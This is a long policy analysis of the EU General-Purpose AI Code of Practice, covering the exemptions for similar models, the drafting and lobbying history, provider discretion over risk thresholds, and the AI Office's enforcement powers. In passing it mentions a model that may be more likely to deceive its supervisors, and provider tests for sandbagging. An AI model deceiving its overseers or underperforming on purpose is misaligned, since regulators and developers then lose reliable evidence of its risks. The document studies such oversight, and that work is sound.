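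A provider could reply that B has completed all four steps, and that the Code requires less within them. The stricter reading fits the Code's purpose better, because a chain would let a provider avoid outside tests indefinitely. It would still help if the AI Office confirmed the stricter reading.

Even if the AI Office allowed chains, the provider's own risk tiers would limit them. If the provider's next cyber offence tier started at 60 points, E would reach it and need that tier's safeguards, whichever model the provider compared E with.

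The safety margin also matters in this example. If each score comes from 500 separate tasks, chance alone can shift the difference between two models by about 6 points in either direction. The measured rise of 3 points from A to B could then be a real rise of 9, which is over the limit of 5. With 10,000 tasks, the error shrinks to about 1.4 points, so the real rise could be as high as 4.4 and B would still pass. A provider using this route therefore needs a large benchmark, even if each task is short.

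### What happens if the reference model loses its status?

Suppose a provider used one model as the reference for three newer ones, and a serious incident on 1 March 2027 shows that the reference model's cyber risk isn't acceptable. By 1 September, the provider must either find another suitable reference for each newer model or do all the assessment work it had skipped, including external evaluation.

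Six months is generous by the Code's own figures, since a 20-business-day public call for evaluators followed by 20 business days of testing takes about eight weeks. The extra time is easier to justify if many models relied on the same reference model.

The provider may have to reassess the three newer models before September, however. A serious incident involving a "similar model" is one of the listed grounds for updating a Model Report, and the Code's glossary counts a safe reference model as a similar model.

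### Models weaker than a downloadable one

A model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download is exempt from Commitment 6, so the provider doesn't need a Security Goal for it. The exemption can begin long after the model's release, when another company publishes the weights of a more capable model. All the other commitments still apply.

The exemption makes less sense for sabotage than for theft. An attacker who secretly altered a bank's AI model could do a lot of damage even if a stronger model were free online. The Code itself includes protection against sabotage in its list of security measures.

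The Code also doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. A model could be weaker than a downloadable one at most tasks but stronger at designing viruses. Given the chapter's purpose, the provider should compare the capabilities that matter for systemic risk.

The exemption comes from the Code. Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act has no equivalent and requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk, so a signatory would be unwise to leave an exempt model unprotected.

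### Avoiding repeated work

A provider can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still valid. Unlike Appendix 2, this rule is about one model over time. For example, if a provider gives its model a web browser, it might reuse its review of the research on biological weapons but would have to run the hacking tests again. In the Model Report, a provider can also refer to information it has already sent the AI Office instead of repeating it.

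### Smaller companies

The Code makes some duties simpler for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees under the EU's definition, and for small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. Both categories also have financial limits. These companies may:

- give less detail in the Model Report, as far as their size and capacity make this necessary;
- have one board member oversee systemic risk instead of a committee;
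- have the board review the company's risk management periodically instead of setting up an internal audit function;
- ask the AI Office for support with external evaluation and with access for outside evaluators.

The last of these only offers help and leaves the duties in place. A recital adds that smaller companies "may be exempted from some reporting commitments", but no measure fully exempts them from the Model Report.

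A start-up with 100 employees, billions in investment and almost no revenue could count as a small or medium-sized enterprise and still train a very capable model. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) sensibly proposes weighing the burden of an evaluation against the provider's size and capacity, while also considering how far the provider's constraints are "self-inflicted". Under this approach, a rich start-up that chose not to hire testers would have a weak case for submitting a less thorough report. AI Office staff co-wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

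### Are the reliefs justified?

The main argument for allowing reduced assessments is that outside testers and regulators have limited time, while the number of models above the compute threshold is likely to keep growing. If 30 models a year closely resembled ones already accepted, and each needed 20 business days of outside testing for each of the four specified risks, a single team would need 2,400 business days, or nearly ten years, to test one year's models. The same testers could learn more from a model with new capabilities.

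As Mougan and colleagues explain, the EU principle of proportionality means that a regulator shouldn't require a burdensome evaluation if a lighter one is equally effective. They suggest starting with simplified tests, because a model that clearly fails these is unlikely to succeed at the real task.

The same paper shows where Appendix 2 is weak. One of the paper's examples is HonestCyberEval, a test that takes little effort to run and shows a model the pieces of code that contain planted flaws. Real attackers don't get such hints, so success is only a weak sign of danger, though failure despite the hints is informative. If the old and new models both score 98%, the test can't show whether the new one is much better at attacking real software. The team recommends moving to more demanding tests when the low-effort ones are saturated, meaning that models already score close to the maximum.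 Appendix 2 requires benchmarks that are relevant and at least state of the art, so the AI Office could reject a comparison based on a saturated one.

The condition about known differences has a similar weakness, because a provider that tests less will know of fewer differences. For example, a new model might be no better at hacking than its predecessor but more likely to deceive its supervisors. Outside testers are useful partly because they may notice what the provider missed. During the drafting, the *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, defended external assessment as essential to protecting European citizens.

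WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, objected to a similar exemption in the third draft of the Code, but overstated its case by arguing that such concessions would be unprecedented in the regulation of other industries. Since 1976, American law has let makers of many medical devices get clearance by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. However, the American regulator reviews the comparison before the device goes on sale, whereas under the Code the provider makes the comparison itself and the AI Office may not see the justification until after release.

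On balance, the exemption from external evaluation is easy to defend for a model that is clearly weaker than its reference model, but much harder to defend for one that roughly equals the provider's best model, because a small error in the comparison could then hide a new danger.

### Has anyone used Appendix 2?

No signatory seems to have publicly announced that it has claimed one of the exemptions. Outsiders might not find out if one did, because the justification goes into the Model Report, and a similarly safe model doesn't need a public summary. Anthropic's public comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5 is the same kind of argument, but a company can make it without claiming an exemption, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic used Appendix 2.

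## How was the Code drafted, and what did lobbying change?

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, already included the idea of asking less of a model that resembles a safe older one. Many other provisions changed over the next eight months. Companies got several of the changes they had asked for, but only some of these can be traced to their requests.

### Who wrote it?

The AI Office selected thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), it looked for expertise, experience and independence, including the absence of financial interests, and for a mix of genders and countries. The experts led four working groups. The first covered transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote what became the Safety and Security chapter:

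- **risk assessment**, chaired by Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher;
- **technical mitigation**, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist;
- **governance**, chaired by Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

More than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest in taking part in the drafting, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The approved organisations included AI developers, other businesses, universities, rights groups and authors' associations. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The first draft received 354 responses and the second 336, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

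Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, four weeks over Christmas for the second, and less than three weeks for the third, which came out in March 2025. A large company could assign a policy team to the work, while many civil society organisations relied on one or two people for the whole process.

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, but the final text came out on 10 July, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties started to apply. The Commission published no further draft between March and July, so the last round of changes is the hardest to follow from outside.

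### Four versions compared

The first column of text in this table comes from the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risks | Six, including "large-scale discrimination" | Five, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Four, with discrimination listed only for "potential consideration" | The same four, plus a duty to search five broad types of risk |
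| External evaluation | "Sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | Only if the model may add to the risk from models already on the market, or the provider lacks expertise | Compulsory "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Compulsory for each risk, with two exceptions |
| Acceptance criteria | A tier of "intolerable" risk, but a cost-benefit analysis may justify going ahead | An "unacceptable" tier for each risk, if possible on a "fixed and comparable scale" | "Pre-defined" criteria that "inform" the decision | The provider's own tiers and a safety margin; it may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable |
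| Public disclosure | The Framework and the report on each model, with redactions | The Framework and Model Reports "or similar documents" | Information "where necessary" to assess and mitigate risk | Summaries, "if and insofar as necessary" |

The list of compulsory risks shrank twice. The first draft listed automated AI research separately from loss of control, and the second shortened the list mostly by making it part of "loss of human oversight". Only the third draft removed a subject entirely.

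The final text is stricter on external evaluation than the second draft in one respect. The second draft, from December 2024, would have let a provider avoid outside assessment by showing that its model was similar to one already on the EU market. The final text also requires that older model to meet the conditions for a safe reference model. But it gives external evaluators a narrower job. The first draft suggested that they might review the company's safety framework and its evidence, whereas the final text only requires them to test the model. They can report that a model is good at hacking without assessing whether the company was right to release it.

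The acceptance criteria became stricter in one way and looser in another. Under the first draft, a company whose model failed its own conditions could still have gone ahead if it presented a cost-benefit analysis. That option was gone by December. The drafters later also dropped the plan to define tiers on a common scale where possible, which would have made it easier to compare how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat biological weapons. The second draft also expected companies to follow any AI Office guidance on what level of risk is unacceptable.

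Public disclosure weakened at every stage. The second draft proposed, as one performance indicator, that companies publish each Model Report within five days of releasing the model. The final text sets no deadline for publishing even the summary.

### Should discrimination be on the list?

The main dispute was whether every provider should have to assess risks to fundamental rights, particularly discrimination, in the same way as risks from CBRN weapons and loss of control. The second draft gave the example of biased models used in automated decisions that affect many people. The draft excluded intentional misuse, so the risk concerned what a model tends to do in normal use.

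The third draft moved discrimination to the optional list. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, objected that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk expressly mentions fundamental rights and that Recital 110 of the Act gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups added that the Code would be a poor basis for a future technical standard if it included fundamental rights only for information.

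The letter also argued that the draft departed from the international scientific report on AI safety, which covers risks to fundamental rights. Bengio led both that report and one of the Code's working groups, so researchers who worry about catastrophic risks may also think discrimination is important.

Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, expressing "great concern". Under the third draft, a company had to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression group, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

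Google and Microsoft wanted discrimination moved to the optional list. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper on the second draft, argued more generally that the mandatory list should contain only risks that developers can effectively mitigate in the model itself. A developer doesn't know how an employer will use its model to rank job applicants, or which applicants the employer will reject. But if a model learned a bias in training, thousands of employers may end up with the same bias, and none of them can retrain the model. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made a similar point about the Code in general when she compared these models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every vehicle that contains one.

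Those focused on AI safety made a different case. Hacker and colleagues describe negotiations in which one side wanted to concentrate on extreme risks to society or even human survival, while the other wanted equal attention for harms that may already be happening to vulnerable people. Including those harms would have made it harder for providers to predict their costs.

The Act's narrow definition gave the first side some support. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a risk currently qualifies as systemic only if the most advanced models make it significantly greater. Discrimination might pass that test, for example if employers let more capable models make whole hiring decisions that they never trusted older models to make. A provider could check by comparing newer and older models, but the answer may differ from model to model. This is a reasonable argument against treating discrimination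 as systemic in every case, but it also applies to harmful manipulation, which stayed on the list.

### The compromise

Under Appendix 1 of the final text, every provider must look for five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, but none of the four specified risks is about discrimination. Hacker and colleagues call the fundamental rights category a pathway for concerns about discrimination to re-enter the assessment, but doubt that providers and the AI Office will use it much.

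Suppose a provider believes that its new model poses little risk of either a biological attack or discrimination. It must still assess the risk of a biological attack in full, normally with outside evaluators. It can stop assessing discrimination at the first step if it concludes that the risk isn't systemic, but it must make that judgement, which is more than the words "potential consideration" suggested in March.

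Companies could reply that the AI Act deals with discrimination elsewhere, through its rules for high-risk AI systems such as recruitment software. That argument is weaker now than in 2025 because the AI Omnibus has postponed those rules. A biased recruitment tool can therefore fall outside both sets of duties until at least December 2027.

### Who had access to the drafters?

The chairs held separate workshops for model providers. The reported invitation list included fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the promised minutes.

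Most participants instead joined large online meetings. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. During the meetings, they could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. According to van der Geest, the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible. The European Writers' Council complained to Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure".

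There is a case for talking to providers separately, though it doesn't explain why the other participants couldn't read the minutes. Providers know how they train and test their models, and a requirement that no company can carry out is of little use. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers, which is true by number of organisations. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Act didn't require the AI Office to include civil society at all.

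The investigation also looked at the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a partner award from Microsoft. Accenture, a partner of several AI developers, had bought the second firm, Intellera. The third, the think tank CEPS, counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and sometimes summarised written comments for the drafters, which could affect what the drafters noticed. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest but may be politically problematic. The investigation found no example of a consultant changing the text in a client's favour. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that in June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl took their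 concerns to the European Ombudswoman, who handles complaints about EU institutions.

Access seems to have remained unequal in the last months. On 30 June, ten days before the Code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the process was ending.

### What companies and governments asked for

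Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and both Meta and Google suggested in early 2025 that they might not sign. This gave them leverage that other participants lacked, because a voluntary code that no major developer signs would achieve very little. One civil society representative said that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke". About a week after the two companies criticised the Code, Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden", but Meta eventually refused to sign.

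Other industry papers were more specific. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, also unsigned, objected to committing a fixed percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment, giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models, and assessing the company's safety framework every six months. The final text requires a Framework assessment every twelve months. The first draft had also said once a year, so this may not be a concession to industry.

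A third unsigned paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, gives a better idea of how far such requests succeeded, because only one round of drafting followed it. The table compares six of its requests with the final text.

| Request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Make external assessment voluntary | Still compulsory, with two exceptions |
| Take harmful manipulation off the compulsory list | Still on the list |
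| Don't require providers to monitor the model in their own products | Still required |
| Drop the extra assessment for each model, due four weeks after notification | Gone |
| Drop the reporting of near misses | No separate reports, only patterns likely to be connected to a serious incident |
| Make qualifications for internal testers optional | Qualifications appear only as indications of expertise |

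The three failed requests would have removed much more from the Code than the three that largely succeeded. The paper made a decent case against the extra assessment, for example, which would have required companies to describe a model's risks before they had finished training it and would have overlapped with the later Model Report.

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU had also sent the Commission a letter against the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, says that in the letter the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The letter followed a February executive order that threatened tariffs on countries that tax or fine American technology companies.

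IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported in July that technology businesses and their customers had also pressed the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act, and that the Commission had refused for the time being. The duties for general-purpose models started to apply on schedule, despite the companies' campaign and the American letter.

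### Which changes resulted from lobbying?

The best evidence is in the notes the chairs added to the second draft to explain why they had changed each part. In some of these notes, they give the providers' objections as the reason.

- **Timing of the Model Report.** The first draft required companies to send their reports to the AI Office before release. Providers worried that this might imply a need for approval, so the chairs moved the deadline to the release itself. The final text allows some reports to arrive even later.
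- **Publication.** Providers complained that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The chairs allowed more redactions and accepted system cards as a substitute.
- **External assessment.** Providers feared that compulsory outside assessment would turn into a licensing system, while other participants wanted stricter rules. The chairs limited the duty to certain cases and specified who would count as a qualified assessor.

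The change to the Model Report's timing matters most. Under the first draft, the AI Office could have read the test results and raised objections before the model was released. Now it may not see the results until customers are already using the model.

These notes show that companies' objections changed the text. They don't show that anyone acted improperly, because consultations exist to let people object. Companies also weren't the only ones to benefit, since the same draft set out whistleblower protections in more detail at the request of various participants.

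The evidence that lobbying led to the removal of discrimination is weaker. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for the removal in confidential papers to EU governments, and the next draft made the change. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the companies "got their way". The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, but it doesn't show why the chairs agreed.

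There was also a legal reason to shorten the list. In a note in the second draft, in December 2024, the AI Office warned that the definition of systemic risk has to be the same for all providers, including those that don't sign the Code. It said parts of the list might therefore belong in its own guidelines. The third draft then removed discrimination from the list. Lobbying probably made the removal more likely, since the companies could refuse to sign, but the published evidence isn't enough to establish whether discrimination would have stayed on the list without lobbying.

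An industry paper complained that the performance indicators created perverse incentives, and the third draft dropped them. The chairs wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Removing some of the indicators changed little. For example, one set a target of defining an unacceptable tier for 100% of identified risks, which the measure itself already required.

One change also followed a request for stricter rules. During the final round, the think tank interface proposed making external assessment compulsory unless a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The public call that the final text gives as an example also lasts four weeks. Interface may have persuaded the chairs, or both may have thought four weeks was reasonable. The chairs did keep the exemption for similar models, which interface's proposal would have excluded.

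### The chairs' own account

In a statement published with the final text and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the Safety and Security chapter call it the best framework of its kind in the world. They attribute it to several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They don't say which provisions they gave up or for whom, and they don't discuss the criticism of the provider workshops.

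The chairs asked the Commission for regular updates to the Code, a clearer scope, more staff for the AI Office, a unit to follow developments at the frontier, closer international cooperation and better protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection had been a separate commitment in all three drafts, but in the final text, protection against retaliation is only part of the measure on healthy risk culture. The chairs described whistleblower protection as a gap in the law and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for employees to report anonymously.

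## How much does the Code leave to the provider's judgement?

The drafters abandoned a common scale for risk tiers, so each provider now defines its own. The provider's discretion over other matters varies by measure. In the European Commission's text, some requirements are fixed, and the AI Office can check them by looking at dates or counting. Others are bounded, meaning the Code sets a minimum and the provider chooses how to meet or exceed it. The rest are open and usually contain a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

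| Topic | Fixed | Bounded | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | The four specified risks | Examples of other risks that the provider must draw on | How many scenarios to write for each risk |
| Testing | Five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Methods that are at least state of the art | Which trigger points to use for quick tests |
| Acceptance | No release unless the risks are acceptable | At least one tier that the model has not reached | Where the limit of acceptable risk lies |
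| Reporting | Framework to the AI Office within five business days | Updates at least every six months for the most capable models | What counts as "a reasonable amount of time" for other updates |

Most of the fixed requirements concern timing and coverage. The matters left to the provider's judgement include how much risk a released model may carry, which is the question most important to the public. Even the fixed requirements leave some room for judgement. For example, the five samples must come from each "relevant" evaluation, so the provider first decides which evaluations are relevant.

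Under the Code's glossary, a list that follows the word "including" is a minimum, while a list of examples is only a suggestion. The Security Goal must therefore cover insider threats, which follow the word "including". Filtering training data is only an example of a safety mitigation, so a provider may decide not to do it if its other mitigations are good enough.

### How good is "appropriate"?

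The Code requires appropriate scenarios, risk tiers, safety margins, mitigations and monitoring. It defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A measure can meet this definition at any of three levels:

- **best practice:** the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at the time;
- **state of the art:** the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice;
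- **more innovative methods:** anything that goes beyond the state of the art.

Taken alone, this definition would often let a provider stop at best practice, which the industry sets for itself. If every large company accepted the same weak test as the best available, that test would meet the definition. A recital mostly prevents this, because in it signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. For example, a simple quiz might be enough to rule out help with biological weapons if the model failed even basic biology questions.

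The measures on evaluations, elicitation, risk modelling and risk estimation require at least the state of the art. This is demanding because people outside the industry can raise the standard. If a university publishes a clearly better test for sandbagging in March 2027, a provider that keeps using its 2026 test may fall short, even though no rule has changed and no competitor has done better. Once all providers accept the new test, it becomes best practice, and the state of the art is then something more advanced.

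Read literally, the definition could require a method that doesn't exist, because the best known method is sometimes the one everyone already uses. The sensible reading is that the provider must then use that method and look out for a better one. The provider doesn't have to choose the most expensive method either, because under another recital a more efficient alternative counts as an advance in the state of the art if the provider can demonstrate that it makes the model at least as safe or secure.

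These terms are easy to misread. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a guide for businesses, describes the state of the art as including "current best practices", which contradicts the glossary. It also wrongly describes trigger points as computing thresholds that bring in extra legal duties. Its criticism that companies get too little operational guidance on risk assessment is fair, and these errors are some evidence for it.

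### What limits the provider's discretion?

The main check on a provider's judgement is that it has to explain its choices. It must justify its trigger points, acceptance criteria and forecasts in its Framework, and its decision to proceed in the Model Report. It must also justify any departure from the listed security measures. The check is weaker for scenarios, because no measure expressly requires the provider to explain why it wrote, say, three rather than ten. The AI Office can ask for records of key decisions, but it would first have to notice that a scenario was missing.

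Requiring signatories to give reasons doesn't guarantee that the reasons will be good, but requiring them to interpret every measure in light of its purpose helps. For example, a provider whose model can break into hospital networks could hardly claim that a single scenario about teenagers hacking for fun was appropriate.

In one recital, Signatories recognise that the precautionary principle is particularly important for risks that science can't yet fully assess, so a provider shouldn't drop a risk just because nobody has measured it. They also recognise that they should take current trends in adoption and development into account when they identify risks. But the principle doesn't determine how much caution is enough, and another recital calls for effort in proportion to the risk. In a dispute, the provider and the AI Office could each cite a recital in support. Mougan and colleagues connect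 both recitals to the Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, so they see precaution and proportionality as compatible.

AI Office guidance could be the strongest check on a provider's judgement. Signatories accept that they must interpret the chapter in line with any guidance the AI Office issues on the AI Act, so the AI Office can narrow an open term without revising the Code. The European Commission's planned scoring system for external evaluators would narrow the term "independent". In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the chairs asked for ongoing guidance, as new developments change what compliance requires.

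The European Commission's October study of Commitment 8 gives an example of such an interpretation, based on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. A published study isn't necessarily official guidance, but a provider that ignored this one would need to explain why.

### How two signatories could reach different answers

The April 2026 releases of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show what can happen when companies set their own thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares the two models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which GPT-5.5 completed in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

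OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 in its High tier for cybersecurity, introduced safeguards and launched a programme for vetted users. Mythos Preview did not trigger any threshold in Anthropic's public policy, which had none for cybersecurity. Anthropic still restricted the model to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability.

Signatories must set a cyber threshold, because cyber offence is one of the four specified risks and needs tiers, but the Code may let them set very different ones. Suppose company A's tier starts at a 10% success rate on this test and its model scores 20%, while company B's tier starts at 80% and its model scores 60%. A must add the safeguards it planned for that tier and B doesn't have to, even though B's model succeeded three times as often. If A also has a higher tier that its model hasn't reached, both companies can claim to adhere to the Code, since both tiers are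 measurable and describe what a model can do.

The AI Office could challenge B's measurement. If B's 60% came from only ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 88%, so a proper safety margin might put the model in the tier. If B then ran 100 attempts and 60 succeeded, the plausible range would shrink to about 50–70%, and this objection would fail. The AI Office would then have to argue that 80% was the wrong threshold, and the Code contains no number to support that argument.

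### Two proposals for making providers easier to compare

GovAI's study of biological risk, published on 19 October 2026, concludes that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate that risk. It finds that results are hard to compare, that trusted access programmes receive less consistent attention, and that outsiders have little insight into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to worrying findings.

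Escalation matters, for example, when a tester finds in the second week that a model can correct mistakes in a dangerous laboratory procedure. The Model Report should include that result, but it might not show who heard about it, how quickly, or whether anyone proposed a delay.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and names five as priorities. It notes that some of the nine depend on the AI Office, such as through new guidance or a revised Code. The chapter's wording suggests that only the last two priorities in this table would need a revised Code, and only if they are to be compulsory for signatories.

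| Priority | What the Code already requires | Does it need a revised Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the biological risks of trusted access | A description of each version in use and how its risks differ | Probably not |
| Establish monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release | Monitoring, incident reports and clear responsibilities | Probably not, though guidance could describe an escalation procedure |
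| Report how well safeguards resist biological misuse | Tests of safeguards under attack, and all relevant results | Probably not |
| Map capability thresholds to named responses | A "high-level description" of the mitigations for each tier | Yes, for binding detail |
| Report biological uplift in a standard format | All relevant results, but no common format | Yes, for a compulsory format |

A voluntary template might achieve much of the last priority's benefit sooner. If most providers used it, the AI Office could ask the others for the missing figures.

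In November 2026, Martino Lena proposed making decisions comparable, whereas GovAI wants comparable results. She starts from the observation that some choices look technical but aren't, such as how to count refusals in a capability test. People also disagree about what "harmful" means, and better science alone won't settle that disagreement.

She proposes that the next revision of the Code introduce a public taxonomy of the points where such choices arise, from risk identification to monitoring after release. The AI Office would be responsible for the taxonomy. Providers would identify where each of their decisions falls in it and state the principles behind the decision, but would remain free to decide as they liked. The AI Office could then see which positions are common and which companies are consistent outliers.

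The taxonomy would work well for refusals. One company might enter "counted as success", another "counted as failure" and a third "left out", and the AI Office could take this into account when comparing their scores. The taxonomy would work less well for the decision to stop testing, because every company could write that it stopped when it had enough evidence. It also wouldn't resolve the dispute over company B's 80% threshold, because B could keep the threshold even though the choice would be easier to criticise.

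### Should providers have less discretion?

The main argument for discretion is that the science is too young for fixed rules. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes the variation among companies' safety frameworks to the early stage of the field. Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds, but their results partly support this argument. They were able to propose a threshold for cyber risk, which requires enhanced safeguards if a model completes the 32-step attack even once within a set computing budget, but they found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. A badly chosen threshold could block a useful model or make a dangerous one look officially safe.

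Companies can also cite Meta's objection that the Code already goes beyond the Act. On this view, setting hard limits where the Code now uses open terms would take it further beyond the Act, and some signatories might withdraw.

The opposing argument is that nobody can compare or enforce limits that companies set for themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that organisations lack a shared baseline and that companies habitually measure their models against competitors'. If every company accepts slightly more risk than the last one did, each can describe its own increase as small.

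A company may even struggle to apply its own limit. Anterola and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company admitted that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The wording of the upper threshold, taken at face value, covered many existing models, though Anthropic considered that reading too literal. A regulator could hardly have proved that the company had broken a limit this unclear.

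Immature science explains only part of the vagueness. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the safety organisation SaferAI scored 12 companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. These were public documents from before enforcement began, so the Frameworks that signatories now give the AI Office may be better.

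The gap between the median and the best existing practice was smallest for risk analysis, at 17% against 39%, and largest for governance, at 20% against 75%. This suggests a reasonable case for discretion in risk analysis, where even the best practices fall well short of what the researchers wanted. The case is much weaker for governance, because a company can specify who can stop a release without any new science.

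Although the objection that the Code exceeds the Act is a reason to be careful about adding duties, it doesn't justify leaving existing terms vague. A provider that misjudges what "appropriate" means may not find out until after release, when the AI Office disputes its assessment and customers already depend on the model.

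## How does the AI Office check what signatories do?

In the first year after the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, the AI Office checked providers' work mainly by talking to them. It couldn't yet force companies to hand over documents. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a question-and-answer page, explains that the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" to improve how the companies assess and mitigate systemic risks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, remembers the approach as very cooperative.

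The Commission gives no examples of these dialogues, but an invented one might go as follows. A provider's Framework has only two trigger points for quick tests in a year-long training run, and the AI Office asks why. The provider answers that it can predict a large model's abilities from smaller ones. The AI Office asks for its past predictions, which were accurate for biology but far too low for hacking. The provider adds a monthly hacking test, so no one has to decide whether having only two trigger points broke the Code.

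The AI Office still calls the dialogues its "first tool of choice", probably because much of the Code depends on words like "appropriate", and a conversation can settle what they mean for one model much faster than a legal case can. In July 2026 the AI Office expected to continue the dialogues after it gained its enforcement powers, if anything more intensively, and to use those powers where talking wasn't enough.

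A provider can answer slowly or vaguely in the dialogues, because it risks a fine for its answers only after a formal request. Outsiders can't see what the AI Office asked for or whether the provider supplied it.

### What can it do if talking fails?

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out the powers that started on 2 August 2026.

| Article | Power | What it involves |
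|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request information | The provider must supply documents such as its Model Report |
| 92 | Evaluate a model | If the information is insufficient, or the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model or appoint experts to do so |
| 93 | Require measures | The provider must comply, add mitigations or, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
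| 101 | Fine the provider | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Christoph puts the maximum fine at 1% for providers that ignore a request or refuse access to a model, but Article 101 sets the same 3% maximum for them as for other violations.

Before it demands access to a model or orders the provider to take measures, the AI Office can start a "structured dialogue", a formal step under the Act. If the provider then offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For example, a company might promise to run all its hacking tests without internet access. The AI Office would then have a specific rule to enforce, which the Code often doesn't provide.

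### Who received the first formal requests?

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The date of 29 August given in some reports therefore can't be right.

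Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported the same day that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests, according to a Commission spokesman. Probably far fewer had to answer questions about systemic risk. Euractiv links the figure of 30 to questions about copyright, and reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their safety and security practices. This matches Mätzler's report of extra questions on Article 55.

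Virkkunen described the subjects of the safety questions to Euractiv. All of them correspond to something in the Code.

| Subject | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Preventing humans or AI from stealing the model, including through physical security | A Security Goal and the measures to meet it |
| Access for external evaluators | Adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate |
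| How the company handles safety recommendations from outside | A description in the Framework of whether outsiders influence release decisions |
| How the company monitors use after release | Continuous monitoring, and free access for some independent evaluators |

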